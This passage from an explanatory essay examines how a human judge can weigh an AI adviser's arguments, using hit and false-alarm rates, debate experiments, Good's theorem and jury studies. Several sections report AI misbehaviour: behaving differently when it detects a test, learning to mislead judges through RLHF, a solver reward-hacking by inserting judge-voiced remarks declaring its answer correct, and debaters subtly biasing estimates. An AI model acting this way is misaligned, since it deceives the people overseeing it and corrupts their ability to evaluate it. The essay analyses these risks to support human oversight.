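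Lowering the false-alarm rate usually helps more than raising the hit rate. Starting from the human consultants' 88% hit rate and 40% false-alarm rate, adding ten points to the hit rate would raise the worth of a conviction from 69% to 71%, while taking ten points off the false-alarm rate would raise it to 75%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used AI judges on programming and logic problems. When an AI argued for its own answer unopposed, the judges became more inclined to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. In three of the five pairings of models, adding a critic cut false alarms by 7 to 10 points and left the hit rate about the same. In the other two, it made no difference.

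The rule also works for debates. A debate judge always ends up favoring one of the two answers, so if she is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, her hit rate is her accuracy and her false-alarm rate is her error rate. For the human debates in Michael and colleagues' study, this gives a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, a ratio of about 5.3.

### An adviser who is usually right

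Even odds are appropriate when researchers assign the AI a side at random. An AI that chooses its own answers might be right nine times in ten, so the judge would start from odds of 9 to 1. If her hit rate and false-alarm rate are still 88% and 40%, the odds rise to about 20 to 1, or 95%, when she is convinced. When she is unconvinced, they fall to 1.8 to 1, and she should still give the AI's answer a 64% chance of being right.

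The judge should still think the conclusion is probably true, even though she has heard the argument and found it wanting. Her failure to be convinced has raised the chance of an error from 10% to 36%, which is a good reason to get a second opinion but not yet enough to favor the other answer.

The starting odds can also be against the AI's claim. If it argues for a kind of claim that is true only one time in ten, such as that a cheap new drug cures a stubborn disease, a judge with the same rates who is convinced should be only about 20% confident that the claim is true.

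A judge who starts at 90% will still be at about 90% after being convinced by an adviser as persuasive as the one in the table's last row.

The judge's final credence can therefore depend mostly on her starting credence, which doesn't come from the session. She should base it on checks of the AI's past answers to similar questions and allow for the chance that this question is different. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI is lying about this question, and that otherwise it is right nine times in ten. Her starting credence is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and being convinced raises it to 85% instead of 95%. Even 85% is too high if the AI is more convincing when it lies than when it makes an honest mistake.

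### Practice questions that are too easy

Ruth can only practice on questions that somebody has already settled, while she most needs the AI's help with unsettled ones. Michael and colleagues used questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. A patient reader can find the answers to those, but the test can't include questions that still divide specialists.

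The errors may also differ from the ones the AI makes. If Ruth's colleague made the faulty programs by inserting mistakes into sound ones, she will learn how well she spots his mistakes. The AI's own mistakes are likely to be harder to spot, since the AI didn't catch them either.

The style of an argument also affects how much a conviction is worth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) rewrote one side of debates about detective stories to use devices such as jargon, padding and fallacies. This moved the verdicts of 369 judges towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. So a record that Ruth built on plainly worded arguments may overstate how much her conviction is worth if the AI later adopts such devices.

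All of this probably makes the measured false-alarm rate too low. If the true rate is 60% instead of 40%, with the hit rate still at 88%, a conviction at even odds is worth about 59% instead of 69%. Ruth can check for this by sorting her practice questions by difficulty. If her false-alarm rate climbs steadily with difficulty, it is probably higher still on the real questions. She can also include questions whose answers will arrive later, such as the result of a laboratory test due next month. Nobody knows these answers during the session, so they are more like the real questions.

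### An AI that argues differently when tested

An AI that wanted Ruth's trust could argue well for true answers and clumsily for false ones during the test. Suppose it convinces her of 88% of the true answers and 10% of the false ones. If true and false answers are equally common, she will conclude that she is right 90% of the time when she is convinced. If the AI later argues for false answers in earnest and convinces her of 80% of them, she will be right only 52% of the time.

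To do this, the AI would have to recognize the test, and current models often can. For *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues gave 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and ordinary use and asked them which were tests. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the real test as more likely to be a test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the commercial models, the newest in each family did best. But these models were asked directly, and an AI that could spot a test if asked might never consider whether it was in one while arguing.

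Some evidence links a model's suspicion that it is being tested to better behavior. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests that includes controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Perhaps the suspicion made it more careful, or perhaps the most blatant dangers both looked like tests and were easy to refuse. In one case, though, the model reasoned that the task was probably a simulation and that refusing might be the correct response, then did the unsafe thing because the operator had asked for it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a new model's alignment because the model had voiced such suspicions too often for the tests to be reliable.

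Testers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from realistic use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed awareness of being tested. The rate in simulated deployment was much closer to the rate in real use than the rate in traditional tests was, though it could still be up to 2.6 times as high as in real use. For Ruth, this suggests scattering known programs among the real ones throughout the year, in the same format, so that nothing distinguishes them.

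If the AI normally chooses its own position, an instruction to defend a faulty program would reveal the test. Ruth could instead wait for the AI to make mistakes unprompted and count how many convinced her before anyone found the error. This is slow, because if the AI is right nine times in ten, she needs about 500 checked answers to collect 50 wrong ones. The count also misses any lies that nobody discovers.

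### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Ruth looks at the AI's quotations and calculations and judges that they favor its answer by 4 to 1. She also notices that she is convinced, so she multiplies by the ratio of 2.2 from her test record and gets odds of almost 9 to 1, or about 90%. This counts the same evidence twice, because the quotations and calculations are what convinced her. Her test record already reflects how arguments like this one affect her, including the effect of the good evidence they contain. If she relies on the record, she should multiply only by 2.2.

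A judge's opinion before the session can cause the same trouble. In the quiz experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, people ended up agreeing with Claude 82% of the time when it was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of 1.8. Those rates partly reflect what the quiz takers already knew, since people who took the quiz alone picked the right answer 70% of the time. A judge with similar knowledge should therefore start from even odds, and the ratio of 1.8 then gives her 65%. If she instead starts with 70% confidence from her own knowledge and multiplies those odds by 1.8, she counts that knowledge twice and arrives at 81%.

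Evidence that played no part in convincing Ruth can change the odds further. After the session, she might run a test payment that every sound program passes and half of the faulty ones fail. A pass doubles the odds that the program is sound, so together with her conviction it gives 4.4 to 1, or 81%. This assumes that the AI is no better at convincing her about faulty programs that pass the test than about those that fail. If it has learned to defend only programs that will pass the obvious test, a pass raises the odds less.

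A judge can still take into account how good the argument is. If Ruth thinks she is harder to fool when an argument includes calculations she can repeat, she can record which arguments in her test had them and work out a separate ratio for each kind. Good arguments will then count for more, by an amount that doesn't depend on how impressive today's argument seems.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

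Even an accurate record goes out of date if developers use the judge's verdicts to train the AI, because the AI may get better at convincing her without being right more often.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect with small models of that period. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Some models answered questions about stories and others wrote programs. Training rewarded them for satisfying an automatic stand-in for a human judge. For the stories, the stand-in was either a model trained on verdicts about such questions or one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, it was the two simplest tests. People then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for a story question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for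 a program, which they could run.

People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The false-alarm rates, measured on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, rose sharply. The last column of the table, calculated from those rates, shows the most a conviction could be worth at even odds if the hit rate were 100%.

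| Task and training reward | False-alarm rate before | False-alarm rate after | Highest justified credence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, verdicts on such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71%, 61% |
| Story questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 68%, 59% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 77%, 68% |

The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But some of its faulty programs passed every test a judge wrote, while the untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so judges had to rely more on their tests.

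These figures now look doubtful as a measure of what ordinary training does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report problems they found in the code. The software cut the stories so short during training that about 87% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text, and the stand-in judge never saw the stories. With almost no way to learn to answer correctly, the model could only learn to sound right. When the researchers fixed these problems for one of the two story settings and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the model did not learn to exploit the stand-in judge. They didn't repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

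The dispute suggests that a record will go out of date fastest when the judge can't check anything. Wen told the critics that human judges in earlier experiments hadn't read the whole story either. The critics replied that those judges had other information to go on. A judge who can't check anything is in much the same position as the stand-in that never saw the story, so training an AI on her verdicts will mostly reward sounding right. If she can often tell when an answer is wrong, the AI can win her approval by getting better at the task.

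In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed the decline during training, though with an AI as the judge. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is zero when the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are equal. When the solver argued for its own solution unopposed, the reward kept rising while this correlation fell steadily, and eventually the solutions got worse. The solver had learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or a critic, declaring the solution correct. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500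 and became more superficial.

When the researchers also trained a critic to attack each solution, the correlation stayed stable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and stayed there as training continued. So an opponent can keep a judge's track record informative for longer, as well as improve it to begin with.

But this worked only when the critic was limited to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The researchers think training by debate will normally lead debaters to exploit the judge in this way unless something restrains them. A judge they had deliberately weakened also believed critics that invented quotations, although letting the solver reply helped. Nobody has run this experiment with human judges, or on questions less clear-cut than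 mathematics.

Ruth's record therefore describes only the version of the AI that she tested. After each round of training on her verdicts, she needs to test the AI again with new questions, and the developers have to keep her test verdicts out of the training data. Otherwise the AI will have practiced on the test, and she will learn little from her false-alarm rate about the programs that matter.

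## Whether to commit in advance to ignoring the AI's arguments, and what that costs

Repeatedly testing an AI takes a lot of work. Ruth could avoid it by deciding now that nothing the AI argues will change her mind, and judging each program on what she knew before the session. The AI could then never talk her into anything. If it convinces people of true and false claims equally often, she would also lose nothing, because being convinced would not be evidence that a claim was true. But most of the advisers in the consultancy experiments were somewhat more convincing when they were right, so ignoring them would mean losing some useful evidence.

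### The case for not listening

The blogger Scott Alexander adopted a policy like this for ancient history. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), he recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, as did the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Each had apparently unanswerable evidence, but one traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis and another to a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe what archaeology professors believe. He would rather not hear a good argument that they are wrong, and if he has to hear one, he will agree that it makes sense without changing his mind.

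The theories contradicted each other, so at most one could be true, but all of them had seemed practically proven to Alexander. This gave him a rough measure of how often false arguments convinced him. Ruth could try the same test by asking an AI to argue for several incompatible answers. Alexander gives a Bayesian justification for his policy. If false arguments are just as convincing as true ones, then being convinced by an argument is no evidence that it is true, and he should stick with what he believed before.

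That justification only holds if true and false arguments convince Alexander equally often. If true ones convince him even slightly more often, he should change his mind slightly, so his reasoning doesn't support refusing to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. He can also fall back on the professors, whereas the judge in the Haron Gorka session had only even odds to fall back on. Alexander limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He admits that only people who never learn to ignore arguments can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

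Alexander stopped listening because he didn't trust his own judgment. A puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke seems to give people a reason to stop listening even when they do trust theirs. If Ruth knows that a program is safe, she can infer that any evidence that it is unsafe is misleading. It seems foolish to let evidence change your mind when you know it is misleading. So she should apparently ignore all evidence against anything she knows, which would be absurdly dogmatic.

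Gilbert Harman, who introduced the puzzle in 1973, replied that people can lose knowledge. Once Ruth reads a log that seems to show an overpayment, she no longer knows that the program is safe, so she no longer knows that the log is misleading. This explains why she shouldn't ignore the log after reading it. But Salow (2024) points out in *Fallibility and Dogmatism* that it doesn't explain why she shouldn't take precautions while she still has the knowledge, such as avoiding everyone who disagrees with her or taking a pill that prevents her from changing her mind. Committing in advance to ignore an AI's arguments would work much like the pill.

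Many philosophers answer that almost everything we know has some chance of being false, so looking at the evidence can be worthwhile even if it will probably mislead. Salow thinks there is a solution that doesn't rely on this. Ruth reasons that the log will either leave her belief unchanged or make her lose a true belief, so avoiding it can't hurt and might help. But if the log would change her mind, it contains strong evidence of an overpayment. On that supposition, she is no longer entitled to assume that the belief she would lose is true, so she can't conclude that she would be better off without the log. Biro (2022), in *"Dogmatism" and Dogmatism*, replies more bluntly that people can only act on what they think they know, which may be false.

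Salow's solution assumes that Ruth will respond rationally to whatever she reads. He notes that if she doesn't expect to, avoiding the evidence needn't be dogmatic. The same applies to a judge who avoids an AI's arguments because she fears it will talk her into things.

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Fantl accepts part of the dogmatic conclusion. He argues that if you know something, you are sometimes entitled to stay fully confident in it after hearing a counterargument, even if you have spent time on the argument, find every step compelling and can't locate a flaw. Many people have been in this position with Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, and went on believing in motion. Fantl thinks the same can hold for controversial matters, such as whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone. Apparently flawless arguments for false conclusions are easy to find, so the fact that an argument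 seems flawless is only weak evidence for its conclusion.

Fantl also thinks amateurs can dismiss arguments more readily than experts. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, he argues that it can be a reason to dismiss an argument that it is too sophisticated for you, because it is then unsurprising that you can't find a flaw. If Ruth has watched a program overpay a customer, she can reject a twelve-step proof that it never overpays without finding the faulty step.

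One objection is that if an expert who found the argument flawless would become less confident, an amateur apparently should too. Fantl replies that an amateur who knows the conclusion is false can presume that an expert would find the mistake, though she may lose that knowledge if she learns that experts have looked and failed. A more serious problem is that his advice is only for people who know the conclusion is false. Someone who is wrong but feels certain will dismiss a correct argument just as firmly. And judges usually call on an AI because they don't know the answer, so they lack the knowledge that would justify dismissing its arguments.

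### Good's theorem

Refusing to listen also seems to conflict with a theorem that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1967. It states that if you can learn something for free before making a decision, learning it never lowers your expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes another forerunner in Hosiasson's 1931 paper.

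Suppose half the programs that reach Ruth are sound. Approving a sound one saves the bank $10,000, approving a faulty one costs it $15,000, and rejecting a program costs nothing. If she knows nothing else, approving a program loses $2,500 on average, so she should reject them all and get $0. Now suppose that she can listen to an AI as persuasive as the human consultants in Michael and colleagues' study, with a hit rate of about 88% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. If she approves a program only when the AI convinces her that it is sound, the average result per program is

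0.5 × 0.88 × $10,000 − 0.5 × 0.40 × $15,000 = $1,400.

She does better by listening, although the AI still fools her about two in five of the faulty programs.

The proof is short. Let *a* be an act Ruth could choose and *e* something she might learn. If she decides now, she has to choose one act for every possible *e*, and the best she can get is

max over *a* of Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* given *e*).

If she learns *e* first, she can choose the best act for each *e* separately, which gets her

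Σ P(*e*) × [max over *a* of EU(*a* given *e*)].

The second amount can't be smaller than the first, because she could always choose the same act whatever she learned. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set a different tax policy in each state. It can do at least as well as one that has to use a single policy for the whole country.

Good's proof assumes, among other things, that listening takes no time or money and that learning the information doesn't change how well the available acts turn out. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes someone who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first read a summary that reveals the villain. The summary would spoil the novel, so they are better off choosing without it. Something similar can happen to a judge whose verdicts train the AI, because rewarding the arguments that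 convince her changes the AI she will face next.

Ahmed and Salow also describe a case in which even someone who reasons perfectly might do better not to look. A clock has a single hand, sixty possible positions and no markings, and at a glance you can only tell where the hand is to within one step. You can pay 60 cents for a bet that wins $1 if the position is odd, or the same for even. If the hand is at 53, you can tell that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you bet on even and lose. In the same way, whenever the hand is at an even position, you bet on odd and lose. You know this beforehand, so you should refuse to look. You can't correct for it after looking, because you would need to know exactly which positions you had ruled out, and that would reveal where the hand is.

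Philosophers dispute whether evidence can work this way. But Ruth and Martin were in a related position, since neither could tell whether their own proof was the sound one.

### When ignoring beats listening

Good also assumed that people will update correctly on what they learn, and Ahmed and Salow point out that his proof needs them to know this in advance. A judge can't take for granted that they will update correctly. Ahmed and Salow cite John Geanakoplos, who traced failures of the theorem to faults such as wishful thinking, forgetfulness and taking a signal at face value. A judge who assumes a claim is true because they feel convinced makes the last of these mistakes.

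In Ruth's example, this did no harm when a faulty program cost $15,000. Suppose it costs $30,000. If she still approves every program that the AI convinces her is sound, the average result is $4,400 − $6,000, a loss of $1,600 per program, so she would be better off ignoring the AI and rejecting everything. But if she updated correctly, she could listen without losing anything. She would know that when the AI convinces her, the chance that the program is sound is only 69%. At these stakes she needs more than 75% to approve it, so she would reject it.

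The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let p be the probability that the program is sound before the session, H and F the hit rate and false-alarm rate, G the gain from approving a sound program and L the loss from approving a faulty one. A judge who would otherwise reject the program gets nothing by ignoring the AI. If she approves whenever she is convinced, she gets pHG − (1 − p)FL on average. Ignoring the AI is therefore better when

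H / F < (1 − p)L / pG.

At even odds, the right-hand side is the loss divided by the gain. The ratio H / F was 2.2 for the human consultants, so Ruth should listen to the AI when the loss from a mistake is 1.5 times the gain from a success, and ignore it when the loss is three times the gain. She should ignore the invented extreme persuader, whose ratio was 1.04, in both cases.

If the judge would approve the program without hearing from the AI, the risk of listening is instead that she will reject a sound program because the AI argued for it badly. Ignoring the AI is then better when (1 − H) / (1 − F) exceeds (1 − p)L / pG.

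Under both conditions, the judge's reaction to the AI's argument is too weak as evidence to justify changing the decision she would have made without hearing the argument. Ignoring the AI only prevents her from making that unjustified change.

### What ignoring would have scored

In Michael and colleagues' results, the average judge did worse in three of the four kinds of session than a judge who ignored the arguments and ended every session immediately at 50% would have done. Such a judge would have scored −1 under their logarithmic score, which took off 0.05 points for each extra round.

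The table gives the published averages and estimates calculated from them. The third column shows the averages without the time penalty. The fourth shows what judges could have scored before the penalty if they had stated the credence their record justified, such as 69% when a human consultant convinced them and 17% when one didn't. The last column applies the penalty to the scores in the fourth.

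| Session | Published average | Without the time penalty | Discounted, without the penalty | Discounted, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the arguments | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Human consultancy | −1.24 | −1.04 | −0.81 | −1.01 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | −1.16 | −0.95 | −0.70 | −0.91 |
| GPT-4 debate | −1.20 | −1.01 | −0.76 | −0.95 |
| Human debate | −0.89 | −0.75 | −0.63 | −0.77 |

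Judges were right in 74% of the human consultancies, but they were so overconfident that they scored worse than if they had ignored everyone and always said 50%, which scores −1. A judge who is right 74% of the time averages −0.83 if she always says 74%, but −1.18 if she always says 95%. Her average falls to −1 if she always says about 91%. In all four settings, judges were overconfident when they were surest. Even in human debates, they were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident.

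In the human consultancies, one gain and two losses took the score from −1 to −1.24. A judge gains about 0.19 points from knowing whether the consultant convinced her, if she uses that information correctly. The judges lost about 0.23 points by stating credences that didn't match their record, and another 0.20 for the time they spent. In general, ignoring the arguments scores better than listening when the judge would lose more through miscalibration and time than she could gain from the information in her reaction.

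Even with perfect discounting, then, the time penalty would have almost exactly cancelled what the judges gained by listening to the human consultants. This estimate is rough and probably slightly overstates the benefit of discounting, because the hit rate and false-alarm rate come from the same 96 sessions. The researchers also chose the time penalty themselves, to make judges stop once another round was unlikely to be worth it. A bank with a lot at stake might set a much lower penalty for a few minutes of Ruth's time.

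Judges of human debates, by contrast, scored higher than they would have by ignoring everyone, even without discounting the arguments and after a deduction for time. Refusing to listen would have lost them 0.11 points, or 0.23 if they could discount properly. GPT-4's consultancies were also worth hearing for a judge who could discount, because GPT-4 defended false answers so badly. So ignoring an adviser scores better mainly when the adviser is skilled, speaks alone and may have been assigned the wrong answer.

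Ruth may be able to get the benefit of discounting without trusting herself to do it. At the end of each session, she could tell a colleague only whether she is convinced, and the colleague could write down the credence that her track record justifies. The colleague, who hasn't heard the argument, then does the updating that Good's theorem requires. If Ruth has a reliable track record and time to spare, this is better than ignoring the AI. Ignoring it makes more sense if she has no track record, or if the AI may have changed since she compiled it.

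### Costs that the score leaves out

If the judges in the 96 human consultancies had ignored the consultants and guessed, they would have been right about 48 times instead of 71. Under the logarithmic score, a few confident mistakes can outweigh those 23 extra right answers. That score makes sense if someone will act on the judge's stated confidence. If the judge only has to pick an answer, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, ignoring the consultants would have been much worse than listening to them.

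The score also gives every question the same weight. In a year of routine approvals, the AI's most valuable contribution might be pointing out that a program the bank already relies on can overpay. A judge who has promised not to listen won't hear this or find out what she missed, so her policy may seem harmless for as long as she keeps it.

A judge who ignores the AI keeps her mistaken beliefs as well as her correct ones. Alexander makes a similar point about people who refuse to believe anything that sounds weird, since in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, skeptics became more accurate even when a lone adviser argued for an assigned answer. They would not have improved if they had committed to ignoring the adviser.

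For developers, verdicts from such a judge are nearly useless as training rewards. If she always says 50%, every argument earns the same reward, so the AI can't learn whether to be truthful or how to argue. If she falls back on her prior opinion, training rewards the AI for choosing answers she already believes. Discounting the AI's arguments avoids this problem but doesn't remove the incentive to mislead her. An AI that gets a reward of 0.69 for convincing Ruth and 0.17 for failing will still learn to convince her by whatever means work.

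### Whether people can keep such a commitment

When a witness mentions evidence that the law excludes, the trial judge usually tells the jurors to disregard it. Sklansky, in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), calls such instructions a familiar feature of American trials. Researchers have tested them for decades, mostly on volunteers who read or hear about an invented case.

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants in total. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and telling jurors to disregard it did not fully remove the effect. Steblay and colleagues call the remaining effect small but quite robust, as quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*. When the evidence favored the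 prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason for it or said only that the evidence was obtained illegally.

*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes an experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers showing that the reason people are given for disregarding evidence can greatly affect whether they do. Students read about a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a neighbor. On weak evidence alone, 24% found him guilty. When the evidence also included a recording of an incriminating phone call, 79% did. When the trial judge told students to disregard the recording because the police had no warrant, 55% still convicted. When the judge's reason was that the recording was inaudible, 24% convicted, the same share as without the recording.

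This is encouraging for someone who wants to ignore an AI, because her reason would be that its arguments are unreliable. The jurors in the warrant group may have thought that the recording was good evidence of guilt and that the rule was preventing a correct verdict. But a recording that nobody can make out also has no content left to persuade anyone. A judge who hears a fluent argument from an AI with a poor record can still follow every step, and may think that this argument is one of the good ones.

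In other studies that Wistrich and colleagues review, an instruction to disregard information sometimes had no effect, sometimes made people overcorrect, and sometimes backfired. In an early Chicago experiment, juries that learned that the defendant had insurance awarded the plaintiff $37,000 on average, but $46,000 when the judge told them to disregard the insurance. Wistrich and colleagues conclude that people often fail to ignore what they know. They are more likely to succeed if the information isn't vivid or emotional, if they don't need it to reach a sound decision, if they aren't busy with other mental work and, most importantly, if something has undermined its credibility.

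Professional judges were not much better. Wistrich and colleagues gave hypothetical cases to 265 sitting judges, including one about a teacher who lost an arm when a truck hit him. Some judges learned that the teacher's lawyer had demanded $10 million in settlement talks, and the materials reminded them that such talks are not admissible at trial. These judges awarded $2.21 million on average, compared with $808,000 from judges who saw no figure. The medians were closer, at $1 million and $700,000. A demand of $175,000 lowered the average award from about $1.4 million to $612,000. But the judges did disregard a confession obtained in violation of the defendant's right to a lawyer. Wistrich and colleagues warn that judges may not be able to tell which information they can ignore.

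Ruth would choose in advance to ignore the evidence, which none of these people did. In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) tested this kind of commitment by asking some mock jurors at the start to commit to disregarding any inadmissible evidence. The case was a shooting in a bar, and the inadmissible evidence was the defendant's old criminal conviction. The study also tested three other measures: a lawyer questioned why the prosecution had brought the conviction up, the trial judge explained why it was of little relevance, and the jurors gave advice to future jurors. Among 322 participants, the commitment alone had no significant effect. Only the combination of all four measures did, raising the chance of a not-guilty vote from 48% to 60%.

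A second experiment with 624 people compared the full package with the ordinary instruction. The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.47 times as high with the ordinary instruction, but this barely passed a one-sided statistical test, and a test across all four groups showed no difference. The old conviction had not measurably affected verdicts, so the package had little influence to remove. These experiments leave open whether an advance promise would work against evidence that strongly affects people, but they give a judge no reason to rely on one.

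Ruth can avoid hearing the argument at all, which jurors usually can't. Wistrich and colleagues say that shielding people from inadmissible information is the best way to prevent it from influencing them. Alexander proposes listening but remaining unmoved when somebody insists on telling him their theory, but a promise to do that is much harder to keep than a promise to stay out of the session. Staying out is also easier for other people to enforce, because a colleague can check whether Ruth opened the transcript but not whether it affected her.

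### Narrower commitments

A judge can exclude some kinds of argument and still hear the rest. Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence similarly lets a trial judge exclude relevant evidence if the risk that it will confuse or mislead substantially outweighs its value. Ruth's test record could help her decide what to exclude. If calculations convince her much more often when the AI is right, but appeals to her sympathy for the customers convince her equally often whether it is right or wrong, she loses little by excluding the appeals. She should probably also exclude arguments that today's case is an exception to her usual rules.

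Someone else has to remove the excluded material before Ruth reads the rest. In a trial without a jury, the judge who rules that evidence is inadmissible has already seen it, and the experiments suggest that it will still influence the verdict. A colleague or a piece of software could do the screening. Either might make mistakes or fall for the AI's arguments too, so it helps to base the rule on something simple, such as whether a passage contains a quotation.

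Another rule is never to take an irreversible step on the strength of the AI's arguments. The condition for ignoring them supports this rule. Suppose a faulty program could cost the bank $1 million, while a sound one still saves $10,000. At even odds, Ruth would have to be more than 100 times as likely to be convinced by the AI when a program is sound as when it is faulty. That requires a false-alarm rate below 1%, and to show she has one, she would need to judge about 300 faulty programs in a row without being fooled once. Until she has that record, a judge who updated correctly on this evidence wouldn't approve the program either, so the rule leaves her no worse off than updating correctly would.

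The rule is harder to apply when refusing to act is also irreversible. If a doctor ignores an AI's case for an urgent operation, the patient may die. An AI could also split an irreversible plan into steps that each look easy to undo. Ruth therefore has to list in advance the acts her rule covers, and consider what happens if she does nothing.

Requiring a delay is milder than either of these rules. Michael and colleagues found that in 8% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge switched to the other answer and immediately ended the session, so nobody could respond to the reasoning behind the switch. They suggest requiring at least one more round after a judge changes her mind, and also after the first round, when a quarter of the mistaken debates ended. Their scoring rule deducts 0.05 points for each extra round. For a calibrated judge who is right 84% of the time, an extra round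 makes up for that deduction if it raises her accuracy to 86%.

An extra round is less useful in a consultancy, where only the AI that convinced Ruth will speak. A longer pause might help there, because it gives her time to look for evidence elsewhere. Persuasion also fades with time, as Hackenburg and colleagues found in their political experiments. But they couldn't test whether it fades faster for false conclusions than for true ones. If it doesn't, Ruth will also lose some correct beliefs by waiting.

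She could also hear everything but count only what she can check. Her credence would then depend on results such as a test payment, not on how convincing she found the argument. Good's theorem is a better guide here, because updating on a test payment is much easier than updating on a skilled argument. The AI could still help by telling her which test to run. But she would have to ignore correct arguments that nobody in the room can verify, which may be most of the correct arguments on difficult questions. And because the AI chooses what to point her towards, checks that all succeed can still favor the wrong answer, as the genuine quotations did in the Haron Gorka session.

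Whichever rule Ruth adopts, she needs a way to change it, or she will still be following it after the AI becomes more reliable. Schoenfield's comparison of plans gives her a reason to choose that way before a session too. She could decide now to drop the rule if her false-alarm rate falls below 5% in the next test, and ask a colleague who hasn't heard the AI's arguments to confirm the figure. If she lets the AI argue for an exception during the session, the rule will fail whenever the AI is persuasive enough to get one.

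## What to check while the AI is arguing

A judge who listens to an AI can still base much of the verdict on facts she can check, which stay true however well anyone argues. If Ruth runs a test payment and the program pays out more than the account holds, no argument about the program's design changes that result. A long case usually contains a few facts like this among many points she can judge only by how convincing they seem, so she has to decide during the session where to focus.

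### What a check leaves open

| What the AI offers | How the judge can check it | What a successful check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-checked proof | Run the proof checker and read the theorem | Whether the theorem answers the question |
| A verified quotation | Let software compare it with the source | Whether the AI left out something more important |
| A single step that a person can test | Test it | Whether the answer depends on that step |
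| A whole case that the judge can only find convincing | No direct check | Nearly everything, so she has to fall back on her track record |

Machine-checked proofs give the most protection. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to solve certain problems even approximately. The October 2026 release included a formal version for Lean, a program that tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, regardless of how plausible anyone finds it.

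If an AI gave Ruth a machine-checked proof that no single payment exceeds the balance, she would still have to read the theorem. The proof could be flawless and leave open whether two simultaneous payments can together exceed the balance. An AI that wanted to mislead her would do better to tamper with the theorem's wording than with the proof.

With quotations, the judge has to watch for selection, as in the Haron Gorka session. An opponent can correct a selection that leads to the wrong answer, but Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that selection can be a problem even when the answer is right. A debater usually has several accurate ways to win and can choose among them for their side effects. An AI could correctly defend Ruth's program using only examples that make a rival supplier look careless. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater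 shades each of its estimates by too little to lose the debate. The judge reaches the correct verdict, but what the debater conveys about an unrelated matter adds up from round to round. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests that the opponent look for small deviations that persist over many rounds.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a software example of checking a single step. One AI has written a large change to a program, and a second AI claims that a function in it returns a wrong value. They trace the function until they disagree only about how a library (a piece of ready-made code) behaves. The first AI cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can quickly look up the version number without understanding the rest of the change.

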